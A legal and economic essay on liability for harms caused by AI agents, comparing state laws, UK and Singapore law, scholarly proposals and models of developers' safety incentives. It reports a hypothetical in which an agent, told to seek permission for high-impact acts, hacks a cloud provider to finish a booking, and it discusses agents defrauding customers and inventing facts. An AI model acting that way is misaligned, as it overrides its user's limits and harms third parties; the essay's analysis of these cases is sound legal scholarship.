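The legislature's original version of New York's RAISE Act, from June 2025, similarly set a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property." The reference to money would have covered purely financial losses. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote the Act largely on California's model. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

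California's SB 53 and New York's Act are safety laws, and neither compensates victims. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, and New York's Act likewise gives victims no right to sue. A claimant could cite a developer's failure to follow its published safety plan as evidence of negligence, but would still need an ordinary tort claim. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that a draft federal bill from June could override several state laws, including three that regulate frontier developers.

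Proposals with quite different purposes use the same kind of threshold. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion, were foreseeable and imminent (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit lawsuits over events such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. Developers would be protected if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. They could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

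Under the Illinois bill, a careless developer whose agent injured one person could be liable in the ordinary way, while one whose agent injured a hundred might owe nothing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, instead proposes a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, let victims sue and ban forced arbitration. Its separate product liability bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer and void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses (Future of Life Institute (2026)).

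### The British legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, published a draft legal statement in January 2026 on liability for AI harms under the law of England and Wales. The taskforce considers that AI systems are not legal persons, so responsibility has to rest with people and companies under ordinary principles of contract and tort.

Those principles draw much the same line as American law. A defendant usually has a duty to avoid causing pure economic loss only if it has assumed responsibility toward the claimant, as an accountant might toward a client. A company that deploys an agent to advise customers could have assumed that responsibility toward them, but the warehouse company assumed none toward the shop.

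The taskforce can't make law, but its views are influential. In 2019 a High Court judge adopted its conclusion that cryptocurrency can be property, soon after the taskforce published a statement on the subject.

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also excludes pure economic loss. It makes producers strictly liable to people who suffer injury, or more than £275 of damage to private property. The Act still follows the EU's old rules and does not clearly cover software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the Act.

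### Singapore and the agent that hacked a cloud provider

Singapore's courts use the same test for a duty of care in negligence whether the loss is physical or financial. They ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties had a close enough relationship (proximity), and whether there are policy reasons against a duty. The fact that a loss is purely economic therefore doesn't settle whether a duty exists. Proximity is often easy to show after an accident because the parties were physically close, but someone with a financial loss may need some other connection to the defendant.

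*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies this test to a hypothetical agent. The paper reports the views of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials. It is not law and makes no specific policy recommendations.

In the hypothetical, Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. She tells it to ask permission before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One night she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her details are in a document stored with cloud provider Z, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks Z's servers to get the document. Its written reasoning shows that it recognized the hack as high-impact but expected Alice to be asleep and the class to fill up. Z suffers more downtime and loses money. The agent also accidentally makes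 public the documents of other customers, some of whom lose money to identity thieves.

Nobody is physically injured, and most of the loss looks purely financial. The group agreed that harm to Z and the others was foreseeable in a general sense, but doubted that Company Y was close enough to them to owe a duty, because Y might then owe one to practically the whole world. One possible answer is that Y meant many people to use its product and would have been expected to fix security problems as they emerged.

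Even if a duty exists, it is hard to say who was careless. Y could have tested how reliably its agent followed instructions and built in stronger approval controls. The model developer could have trained the model to refuse illegal acts. The company that supplied the browser tool has a better defense, since the tool did what the agent told it to. Alice only had to act as a reasonable non-technical user would. She probably did so by telling the agent to ask permission, since having to monitor it constantly would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

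Foreseeability is another obstacle, because hacking seems far removed from booking a class. But courts usually require only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. In the paper's example, a company that deploys a trading agent might not foresee that the agent would steal from other users, but it would foresee that the agent could cause financial losses. The outcome may therefore depend on how broadly a court describes the type of harm.

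The group accepted that the hack could happen even if everyone had taken reasonable care. In that case, negligence law would leave Z and its customers to bear their own losses. Singapore's product liability law would not help them either, because it applies only in narrow contexts and does not cover losses from AI. The hypothetical is plausible, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face two months after the paper appeared.

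Strict liability would help Z, and the group considered having several companies in the supply chain share it. One could pay the victim first, then recover contributions from the others. Some members worried about open-ended liability and about treating careful developers the same as careless ones. A compromise would be to cap the amount or limit claims by the number of "hops" between the agent and the victim.

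The hop approach does not depend on whether the loss is physical or financial. With a one-hop limit, Z could recover for its downtime, but the customers whose data leaked might not. In the warehouse example, the supplier would be one hop away and the shop two. But leaked data can hurt a stranger badly even at two hops, so counting hops might exclude people with stronger claims than those it allows to recover.

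### The warehouse losses under each approach

The table applies these rules to the visitor, the supplier and the shop. The EU row applies if the accident happens in a member state that has transposed the directive and the agent is new enough for the directive to cover. The table omits the SAFE AI Act because the act's effect depends on its final text, and omits SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they provide no compensation.

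| Law or bill | Visitor's injury | Supplier's erased database | Shop's lost trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covered if a product was defective | Not covered, because the data is professional | Not covered |
| AI LEAD Act, if enacted | Covered if the developer broke one of its duties | Covered on the same basis, but apparently only if the owner is an individual | The same, if the connection is close enough |
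| California negligence law, with AB 316 | Covered | Unsettled | Probably not covered |
| English negligence law | Covered | Unsettled | Not covered |
| Singapore negligence law | Covered | Possible, given the supplier's direct dealings with the company | Possible in theory, but proximity is weak |

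## Proposals to keep, move or remove the line

Scholars disagree about whether courts should keep treating financial losses so differently from physical injuries when the same agent can cause both. Some would keep the present rules, perhaps with adjustments, and let contracts govern most financial losses. Ramakrishnan would allow negligence claims for some financial losses, mainly those an agent causes by behaving like a human fraudster. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make businesses pay for physical injuries without proof of fault, but would not make them guarantee the results of financial advice. None of these proposals would make developers pay for every financial loss their agents carelessly cause.

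### Leaving the risk to contracts

Software companies have long been hard to sue. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by the AI policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, gives two reasons: most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world, and lawyers have struggled to define a standard of care for software developers. Developers therefore offer software "as is" and disclaim liability in long contracts. Ball warns that tort liability could bring a dynamic field to "a dramatic halt."

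The contract-first view works well for the $40,000 payment in outcome (b), because the warehouse company and the developer both knew the agent would handle money. They could have agreed on a spending limit, a second approval for large payments or a higher price for more protection. The view works much less well for the visitor, who never agreed to anything.

A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional makes this objection and adds that the terms a bystander would accept depend on what tort law would give the bystander without a contract. Contracts can move a loss from one party to another, but someone has to decide who bears it initially. Suppose an agent exposes a supplier to an expected loss of $500 a year. If the developer would have to pay for that loss, it must offer the supplier about $500 a year to give up its claim. If the supplier would have to bear the loss, the supplier must pay the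 developer to be more careful.

Defenders of contracts can answer that many strangers are connected indirectly through contracts. The shop has a contract with its supplier, the supplier could demand terms from the warehouse company, and the warehouse company has a contract with the developer. In principle, each could pass the risk along for a price. *The Economic Loss Rule and Private Ordering*, a law review article, criticizes the idea that the rule protects such private bargains, particularly in light of changes in contract law. A small shop is also unlikely to ask what software its supplier's customers use, let alone negotiate over it.

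### Finding the cheapest cost avoider

Sharkey thinks courts are already guided by the more practical question of who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. Making that party pay gives it a reason to take precautions.

The approach applies to both physical and financial harm. One of Sharkey's examples is *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether the maker of equipment such as turbines should warn about asbestos parts made by another company and added later. Both the majority and the dissent were looking for the cheapest cost avoider. The majority thought the equipment maker was often better placed to warn, while Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the parts maker was.

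Sharkey (2017), in *Can Data Breach Claims Survive the Economic Loss Rule?*, argues that courts should defer to contracts about who bears the risk of financial loss, but use tort law where a company would otherwise impose costs on outsiders. On this view, the company and the developer should settle the $40,000 payment under their contract, but the supplier has a better case for tort damages because it had no such contract.

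Suppose a confirmation step before mass deletions would cost the developer $20,000, or $20 for each of the 1,000 outside businesses whose databases its agents can access. If nightly backups cost each business $1,500 a year, the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. But fires and ransomware also destroy data, so a careful business would probably pay for backups anyway. A court might then require both precautions and reduce the damages of a business that had no backups.

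*DeVries* shows the main weakness of the approach, which is that judges can agree on the question and still disagree about the answer. Sharkey concedes this. The evidence she wants the parties to submit would help in the supplier's case, which involves a few measurable precautions. It would help less in the shop's case, because a court would also have to decide how far down the chain to allow claims. Sharkey's account of the gas leak case suggests that the shop would probably have to rely on its own insurance.

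In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey propose using negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on how people use the AI and what kind of harm it causes, rather than a single rule for all AI harm. They think courts can often decide whether a company's conduct or design was reasonable without reconstructing how an opaque model reached its decision. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they add that liability for injury and property damage need not determine liability for other losses, and that insurers will respond to demand for AI coverage as they did to demand for coverage of earlier risks.

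The difficulty is that one agent can do several kinds of work. The warehouse agent quotes prices, sends payments, edits databases and drives robots, so a developer might need to price four different legal risks into one product. A large company can manage this. Abraham and Sharkey themselves consider it an open question whether tort law can apply such different rules to what looks like the same technology.

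Herbosch is also fairly optimistic about existing law. The main adjustment he suggests, compensation for a lost chance, helps with causation but does not create a duty of care. The shop would still receive nothing from a developer that owed it no duty, even if better testing would probably have prevented the loss.

### Ramakrishnan's parrot

Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence to more specialized forms of liability. Negligence can cover a developer's internal use of a model, the theft of a model and the free release of one, all of which may fall outside product liability. But he argues that existing negligence law has a "remedial black hole" when an agent does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it.

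Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a customer to do so. Nobody at the developer meant to deceive anyone, so the developer did not commit fraud. It may have been careless in training and testing the agent, but because the customer has lost only money, courts following *Ultramares* and *Robins* would reject a negligence claim.

Ramakrishnan compares this with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and says intelligent-sounding things about the market, and someone who buys shares because of them loses money. The trader owes that person nothing, even if the loss was entirely foreseeable. The orthodox rule treats this trader and the careless developer of a fraudulent agent the same way, though most people would see a large difference between them.

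The comparison is persuasive about the developer, but less so as a claim that the customer has nobody to sue, which Ramakrishnan suggests in a similar example about a sales agent. The business that used the agent made the sale, so the customer may be able to sue it for breach of contract or, as in *Moffatt*, for negligent misrepresentation. The gap matters most if that business is insolvent or untraceable, or if the agent defrauds someone who never dealt with the business.

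Courts could close the gap by requiring everyone to take care not to cause financial loss, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would go much too far. Even a general duty not to enable fraud would be too broad, because it would invite lawsuits against a programmer who taught a teenager to code if the teenager later used those skills to steal.

He instead proposes that developers have a duty to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them. Developers would still be liable only for carelessness. If an agent defrauded a customer, the fraud would show that the customer suffered a kind of harm the duty covers, but the customer would also have to show that better training, testing or monitoring would have prevented it.

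Ramakrishnan gives several reasons for singling out developers:

- Many of them have promised governments that they will guard against such behavior. He admits that this is not an ordinary estoppel argument (one that holds people to statements others relied on), because victims may never have heard of the promises.
- Courts have created new torts before when the law fell behind widely shared views about wrongdoing, as they did with invasion of privacy.
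- Victims depend on the developer's care and can do little to check an agent's honesty themselves.
- The developer made the agent, including its tendency to deceive.

The last reason is the most convincing because it explains why a developer should owe more than the programmer, who taught the teenager but did not create him. The promises are a weaker basis for that duty, since a developer could avoid it by making none.

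### What *Moore Charitable Foundation* adds

Ramakrishnan finds support in *The Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners, Inc* (2023), a decision of New York's highest court written by Judge Cannataro. In 2015 Andrew Caspersen, who worked for the investment bank PJT, sent a client a fake invoice and stole an $8.1 million fee that the client owed the bank. When the bank's staff asked about the missing fee, he said it depended on a later closing. According to the complaint, they should have known that no such closing was planned.

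Caspersen then persuaded a charitable foundation to invest $25 million in a fake loan that promised a risk-free return of 15 percent. He used his work email, the bank's letterhead and a real financial report from its files. He sent $8.1 million of the foundation's money to PJT to cover the missing fee, and lost about $14.5 million of the rest on speculative trades. He went to prison. The foundation sued the bank for supervising him negligently, although it had never been the bank's client and had lost only money.

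The court let the negligence claim proceed. As Cannataro explained, a claimant in such a case has to allege that:

1. the employer knew or should have known that the employee tended to behave in the way that caused the harm;
2. the employer knew or should have known that it could control the employee and needed to do so;
3. the employee committed the tort on the employer's premises, or with resources available only because of the job.

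If the complaint was accurate, the missing fee and Caspersen's false explanation gave the bank enough warning. His heavy drinking and obsessive trading did not, because neither resembled fraud. Judge Singas dissented, pointing out that courts are more selective about allowing recovery for purely financial losses and warning that employers could now owe a duty to almost anyone. The majority replied that the elements of the claim already limit liability. It also distinguished the case from industrial accidents, in which one mistake can cause huge losses.

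The decision supports Ramakrishnan's argument because it allows a stranger to recover a purely financial loss from a defendant that was careless about someone else's fraud. A developer usually learns about its model's tendencies through testing, and Ramakrishnan notes that researchers have already seen frontier models behave deceptively in some test environments. The developer could answer that knowing this is like knowing that bankers sometimes steal, which would not have been enough in *Moore*. But the developer tests the same model it releases, so the results are more like a particular employee's record.

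*Moore* fits AI agents less well in other ways. Caspersen was an employee who committed fraud himself, while current law does not treat an AI agent as a person who can be employed or commit fraud. The third element also fits an agent on the developer's own servers better than a copy that someone has downloaded and runs at home. A court could use *Moore* to support the proposed duty, but would have to extend it.

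### Fraud, blunders and the cases between

Suppose a used forklift is worth $20,000 if it has passed a safety inspection and $12,000 if it has not. A seller's agent falsely tells a buyer that the forklift passed, and the buyer overpays by $8,000. The duty becomes harder to apply when an agent causes the same loss without clearly lying.

- If the agent had read the failed inspection report and said the opposite to close the sale, a human in its place would have committed fraud. Ramakrishnan's duty applies.
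- If the agent mistook another forklift's report for this one, a human would have made an honest mistake. The duty probably doesn't apply, and the buyer has to rely on a claim against the seller.
- If the agent never looked for a report and simply invented the result, the case could go either way. Fraud can include a statement made by someone who knows they have no basis for it, so a court would have to ask whether the agent had anything like that knowledge.

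Invented results may be the most common of these, since language models often state made-up facts with confidence. Ramakrishnan argues that an agent, conscious or not, can have an intention in the relevant sense if it can pursue ends in service of its goals. Logs are useful evidence and may show which documents the agent had read and what it wrote while planning its reply, but a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

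The buyer's claim against the developer depends on the agent's reasons for saying something false. Tort law already makes this distinction for people, and it keeps developers from being liable for every wrong answer an agent gives. Ramakrishnan would also require the victim's reliance to be reasonable, at least to begin with. He thinks claims by people who relied on an agent unjustifiably raise a harder question, because they could expose developers to indeterminate liability.

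Ramakrishnan would consider extending the duty beyond fraud, for example to a "contractual malfunction," in which a business's customer-service AI agent accepts an offer it should have refused. The customer could then sue the developer. He considers this partly because he doubts that contract law or the law of agency would bind the business. But the business would probably often be bound under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, so this extension may be less necessary than he thinks.

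An AI agent might repeatedly enter the database of a company such as Hugging Face without damaging it, but force the company to spend money on investigation and security. A court could borrow from the federal computer-access statute to define a new negligence duty, which would let the company claim those costs without having to prove intent.

Ramakrishnan also suggests a broader alternative that would require developers to take care not to cause financial loss by releasing a model that violates clear safety expectations. This could cover honest mistakes, since most people would expect a purchasing agent not to erase a supplier's records for any reason. But "clear safety expectations" is a vaguer test than fraud, and a court that applied it broadly would come close to the general duty that Ramakrishnan wants to avoid.

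### A malfunction doctrine for negligence

A duty of care does little for a buyer who can't afford to prove that the developer breached it. If the buyer has lost $8,000 and an expert on model training charges $40,000, the claim isn't worth bringing individually. Ramakrishnan would therefore let some claimants reach a jury by showing only that the model clearly malfunctioned. The jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction but would not have to.

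Product liability already allows a similar inference about defects, and negligence law has one called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). One version requires that the thing that caused the harm was under the defendant's exclusive control. This suits a barrel that falls out of a warehouse window better than an agent that takes instructions from a deployer, a user and the web pages it reads. A newer version requires that such accidents ordinarily result from negligence by people in the defendant's position.

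Ramakrishnan would make the newer version more specific. A model would count as malfunctioning if it did something seriously harmful that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. Courts could also treat violations of clear safety expectations as malfunctions. A stronger form of the proposal would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

He argues that claimants particularly need this help because so many of the experts work for the AI companies. Many outside experts used to work for these companies and may still own shares in them. Independent testing organizations depend on the companies for access to the models. Even a claimant with all the documents might struggle to find someone willing to explain them to a jury.

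As in product liability, the deployer or an attacker may have caused the malfunction. A jury that is free to reject the inference can consider these explanations, and the developer can usually produce the logs more easily than the victim can. The stronger version is riskier, especially for developers whose models run on other people's machines, because they may have no logs to produce.

The malfunction doctrine alone would not move the line between physical and financial harm. It would help an injured visitor under current law, because a business already owes visitors a duty of care. A claimant with a purely financial loss would first need the law to recognize a new duty of care, and could then use the doctrine to show that the developer had breached it.

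### Treating an agent like an employee or a company

Vicarious liability makes employers liable for their employees' torts. Some scholars, including Anat Lior, would extend it to AI by analogy, so that a developer or user would be liable if an agent did something that would be a tort if a human did it.

The warehouse company would then have to pay the visitor if a human driver who moved the robot in the same way would have been negligent. The visitor would not need to show that the company's managers were at fault. The approach would also cover a purely financial loss from fraud, since employers can be liable for their employees' frauds. It would not cover a loss, such as the shop's, that a careless human employee could cause without liability.

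Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability would fill much of the gap he identifies, but doubts it works for general-purpose models. One problem is deciding what counts as the agent's job. Suppose a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation. An employer would usually not be liable if an employee did something similar. A developer that has released its model for anyone to download has even less in common with an employer.

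It is also hard to decide when a model has been negligent. Ramakrishnan imagines a chatbot that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is safe. If the chatbot invented the answer, it might resemble a careless professional. If it took the answer from a faulty database supplied by its developer, a court would have to ask whether it should have relied on its developer. That question seems irrelevant, because the user suffers the same harm in both cases and the developer supplied the faulty data in the second.

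Comparing a model with humans helps only when humans do a similar job without it. If nearly every doctor uses the same diagnostic model, the model will look as careful as the average doctor even when it is wrong. An assistant that runs an entire house may have no obvious human comparison.

These objections are strongest if vicarious liability replaces negligence. Vicarious liability could instead supplement negligence in areas where people already have a good idea what careful conduct looks like. A jury can compare a warehouse robot with a careful forklift driver, much as Nilsson wanted a jury to compare GM's car with a careful motorist. Ramakrishnan would still object that holding developers liable for a model's negligence can distort their choice of safeguards. A developer might train a model to refuse suspicious requests even when checking users' identities would prevent more misuse.

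Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company called an A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every legally effective action would carry a digital certificate linking it to the A-corp and, through the A-corp, to an identifiable owner. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, so Arbel and colleagues expect those running an A-corp to avoid torts that could make it lose these resources.

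A-corps could affect liability for financial harm without a change to the economic loss rule. If a court treated the decisions of the AI systems in charge as the A-corp's own, a victim might be able to sue it for fraud without finding a dishonest human. But an A-corp with $5,000 in its account couldn't pay the supplier $140,000. Its owners could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise, the supplier would need the law to require A-corps to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital.

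### No-fault compensation for physical harm

Logue would largely replace lawsuits over physical harm from AI with enterprise liability, under which businesses pay for injuries whether or not anyone was at fault. He thinks this is justified when three conditions hold:

1. The business is the cheapest cost avoider that liability can influence.
2. Consumers don't respond to the risk. They misjudge it, and their health and disability insurers do not charge them more for using dangerous AI products.
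3. The remaining risk is idiosyncratic, meaning that it affects people separately, and insurable, so the business can reasonably include the cost of coverage in its price.

Logue proposes a federal statute modeled on workers' compensation. An agency would award fixed benefits for financial losses and harms such as pain, and injured people could not also bring state tort claims for the same harm. If the benefits covered all of the visitor's $30,000 in medical bills, two-thirds of the $50,000 in lost wages and $25,000 for pain, the visitor would receive about $88,000. A successful lawsuit might bring $150,000, or $100,000 after a lawyer took a third, but the visitor could lose and get nothing.

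Other no-fault schemes spread the cost more widely. Jin Yoshikawa (2019) proposed universal social insurance for personal injuries caused by AI. New Zealand has had such a scheme for accidents in general since 1974. It pays for injuries out of levies and taxes, and injured people generally can't sue for compensatory damages. Neither approach would help someone whose only loss is financial.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict enterprise liability would make people pay for overlapping insurance. Many victims already have health coverage, and if a robot maker must also insure against their medical bills, it will raise its prices. If the extra insurance adds $50 to the cost of each robot but the stricter rule prevents only $30 worth of injuries per robot, the people the rule is supposed to protect would be $20 worse off per robot.

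A statute could reduce the overlap by limiting compensation to losses the victim's own insurance does not cover. But the robot maker would then avoid part of the cost of its accidents, which weakens Logue's argument for making it liable. The statute could instead let health insurers recover their payments from the maker, though this would create more paperwork and disputes. Which approach is better depends largely on administrative costs and on how many accidents the stricter rule would prevent. Geistfeld is right that supporters of strict liability can't take the answer for granted.

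His objection is weaker for many financial losses. Most people have health insurance, but few have a policy that covers an agent buying the wrong printer. Businesses are more likely to have overlapping coverage, because some buy insurance against cyberattacks and fraud.

### Is an execution error more like a market loss or an accident?

Logue would not extend enterprise liability to the ordinary risks of financial advice. If the stock market falls by 20 percent, even clients of careful advisers lose money. Making an AI company cover those losses would make it an insurer of the whole market. He would instead hold AI advisers to a heightened duty of care and duties of loyalty, and make them strictly liable for execution failures.

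An execution failure is something like buying 1,000 shares when the customer asked for 100. It resembles an accident much more than a market loss, because the developer can reduce the risk by testing the agent and checking orders before they go through. The market still affects the size of the loss. If an agent fails to sell 100 shares at $50 and the price drops to $30 before the customer notices, the customer has lost $2,000. It makes sense to hold the developer liable for that drop, because the agent's mistake caused the customer to hold the shares too long.

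The harder question is whether such errors meet Logue's third condition. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1 in 100 chance per year of losing $1,000 to an agent's mistake. If the mistakes are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100,000, and will rarely see more than about 120. If the losses instead come from a single software flaw that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of affecting every customer at once, the average cost is still $100,000 a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 million in a bad one.

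When an AI agent misreads an instruction, the error usually affects one customer, but a faulty update can affect all of them, as CrowdStrike's did. A faulty update could also make thousands of robots collide with people, so the risk of mass failure isn't a good reason to separate financial from physical harm. A strict rule for either kind of harm would probably need a way to deal with mass failures, such as a public fund for losses above a certain amount.

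The boundary between advice and execution also needs to be clearer. An agent that recommends a risky fund is giving advice, and one that buys the wrong fund has made an execution error. An agent told to "invest this sensibly" both chooses the investment and buys it. If it puts everything into one risky company and the company fails, a court would have to decide whether this was poor judgment, which requires proof of carelessness, or a failure to carry out the instruction.

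### The warehouse outcomes under each proposal

In the table, the agent's contract caps the developer's liability at $24,000 and does not cover the supplier. The shop is not included because it would probably recover nothing from the company or the developer under any of these proposals.

| Proposal | (b) The $40,000 payment | (c) The supplier's erased database | (d) The visitor's injury |
|---|---|---|---|
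| Contract first | The company recovers up to $24,000 if the developer broke a promise | No contract covers the loss, so ordinary tort law applies | Ordinary tort law applies |
| Herbosch's adjusted version of existing law | Same as contract first | The supplier recovers if data counts as property, perhaps for a lost chance | The visitor recovers for negligence or a design defect, perhaps for a lost chance |
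| Sharkey's cheapest cost avoider | Same as contract first | The supplier has a good claim if a confirmation step was the cheapest precaution | Whoever could most cheaply have added a safety sensor pays |
| Ramakrishnan's duty and malfunction doctrine | Probably the same as contract first, because the agent was tricked and did not commit fraud | The new duty applies if the deletion resembles a deliberate tort; otherwise the claim depends on whether data is property | A clear malfunction gets the negligence claim to a jury without expert evidence |
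| Vicarious liability | Probably the same as contract first | The company pays if the deletion would have been a tort for a human employee | The company pays if a human driver would have been negligent |
| Logue's enterprise liability | The developer may be strictly liable if this counts as an execution failure | Probably outside the no-fault scheme, so ordinary tort law applies | The visitor receives fixed benefits without proving fault, but can't sue |

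## How each liability rule changes a developer's incentive to invest in safety

A developer that has to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, so where the law draws the line between physical and financial harm affects which precautions developers take. In the standard economic model, a developer chooses how much to spend on precautions, x, to make this total as small as possible:

x + s × p(x) × H

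Spending on precautions makes harm less likely, so a developer keeps spending until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected damages. If the developer pays for only part of the harm, it stops too early, because part of the benefit of further precautions goes to other people. Gómez and Ruiz (2002), in *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort*, call it a basic result of accident economics that companies behave best when they pay for the actual loss to society.

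Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year and cuts an agent's expected harm from $10 million to $4 million. Of the $6 million in harm prevented, 30 percent ($1.8 million) is physical and the rest is purely financial. A developer liable for all harm would buy the safeguard because it would save $6 million in damages, but a developer liable only for physical harm would save just $1.8 million and decline. The safeguard pays for itself only if the developer is liable for at least half of the prevented harm.

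Negligence law may not solve this problem. A court that counted only physical harm in the Learned Hand test would compare the safeguard's $3 million cost with the $1.8 million in physical harm it would prevent, and find it reasonable to leave the safeguard out. Even someone the agent physically injured could then lose a negligence claim, because most of the safeguard's benefits were financial. A court could count the financial harm prevented too, but it would then be requiring the developer to spend money to protect people the developer owed no duty.

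Contracts can further reduce the developer's share of liability by shifting it to deployers, but the Future of Life Institute points out that deployers have limited ability to test the underlying model. Holding deployers liable can still be useful if they can catch errors. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) concludes from a theoretical model that holding an AI system's operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. The paper also finds that the best rule may change as the technology develops.

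### Care and activity

Economists distinguish a developer's level of care, meaning how carefully it builds and tests an agent, from its level of activity, meaning how widely it sells the agent and for what uses. The safeguard in the example leaves $4 million in expected harm. A strictly liable developer must pay for that harm, so it considers it when deciding whether to expand. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for it.

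Suppose selling the agent to another 100 warehouses would each year earn the developer $300,000 and cause $400,000 in harm despite every reasonable precaution. Strict liability for all of the harm would stop the expansion, but negligence would not, because a developer that took those precautions would not be liable. The economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* argues more generally that, under negligence, a careful but risky business has a reason to expand until it gains nothing more from doing so, ignoring the cost of the extra accidents.

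The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this is a serious weakness of negligence law for frontier AI, where the danger may come from behavior that no known precaution would prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. He cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could probably apply the same reasoning to a model that regularly steals, but it would be harder to apply to an ordinary purchasing agent that causes modest harm with each new customer.

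Strict liability can also reduce useful activity too much, because developers don't receive all the benefits of what they make. Suppose a coding feature produces $10 million in benefits a year, the developer earns $2 million from it, and people misuse it to cause $4 million in harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would remove the feature, even though its benefits exceed its harm by $6 million. Some supporters of strict liability propose government subsidies for beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't save this feature, because the developer would still be better off removing it, and that a subsidy for each useful feature would be very hard to administer.

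### Harm larger than the developer's assets

A company can't pay more than it has. If a start-up with $2 million in assets causes a $50 million accident, it loses $2 million and its victims bear the rest. In the model, once the potential harm exceeds a developer's assets, increasing it further doesn't change how much the developer invests in safety.

To illustrate the problem, Ramakrishnan uses the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. Without precautions, the chance of that damage is 2 percent. The developer can choose among three safety programs, and the table shows what each would cost under strict liability.

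| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected loss of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society because it has the lowest total of safety spending and expected harm, $400 million, but the basic program costs the developer the least in total, $60 million.

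Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a developer can escape liability altogether by being careful. His figures support this only if a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care. In that case the developer should adopt it, since $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. If a court would require the comprehensive program, the developer does better by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Its expected loss from liability can never exceed $100 million, so liability alone can't give it a reason to spend $200 million.

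When a disaster would be too large for full liability to be practical, the law can make companies pay more for ordinary accidents. *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, by Chen and Hua, models a product, such as a self-driving car, that can cause ordinary accidents and also carries a small risk of such a disaster. Because the company won't pay for the whole disaster, it makes the product more autonomous than it should be. Raising liability for ordinary accidents above the actual harm, for example to $1.30 for every dollar of harm, can correct this. The paper finds that the higher liability can benefit society even if it reduces research and development.

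The higher charge works less well when a company can do research aimed only at preventing disasters, because that research doesn't reduce the ordinary accidents the company pays for. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting the extreme risk can then perform better than liability.

The model fits agents fairly well because a developer chooses how much an agent may do without asking, much as a car maker chooses how much driving to automate. But courts would have to award damages greater than the ordinary harm, and they usually award nothing for financial losses to strangers. An agent that only writes code or handles payments might also cause almost no ordinary physical accidents, so courts would have few cases in which to add the extra damages.

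### Financial losses that are someone else's gain

The main economic defense of the economic loss rule, made in William Bishop's *Economic Loss in Tort* (1982), is that some financial losses are little or no loss to society as a whole. In *532 Madison Avenue v. Finlandia Center* (2001), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a Manhattan delicatessen that lost weeks of business after a building collapse closed its street. Many of its customers presumably bought lunch elsewhere, so competitors gained part of what the delicatessen lost, which economists call a transfer. Physical harm, such as a broken arm or a van crushed by a robot, produces no matching gain for anyone else.

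If half of the $4.2 million in financial savings from the safeguard consists of transfers, the real financial saving is $2.1 million. Adding the $1.8 million in physical harm brings the saving to society to $3.9 million, so the $3 million safeguard is still worth buying. But full liability would also lead the developer to buy a $5 million safeguard that prevented the same harm, which would waste $1.1 million a year. Liability for physical harm alone would lead the developer to reject any version that costs more than $1.8 million, even though society would benefit from any that costs less than $3.9 million.

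The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that half of the financial saving is a transfer. The $3 million safeguard is worth buying as long as at least $1.2 million of that saving, about 29 percent, is real.

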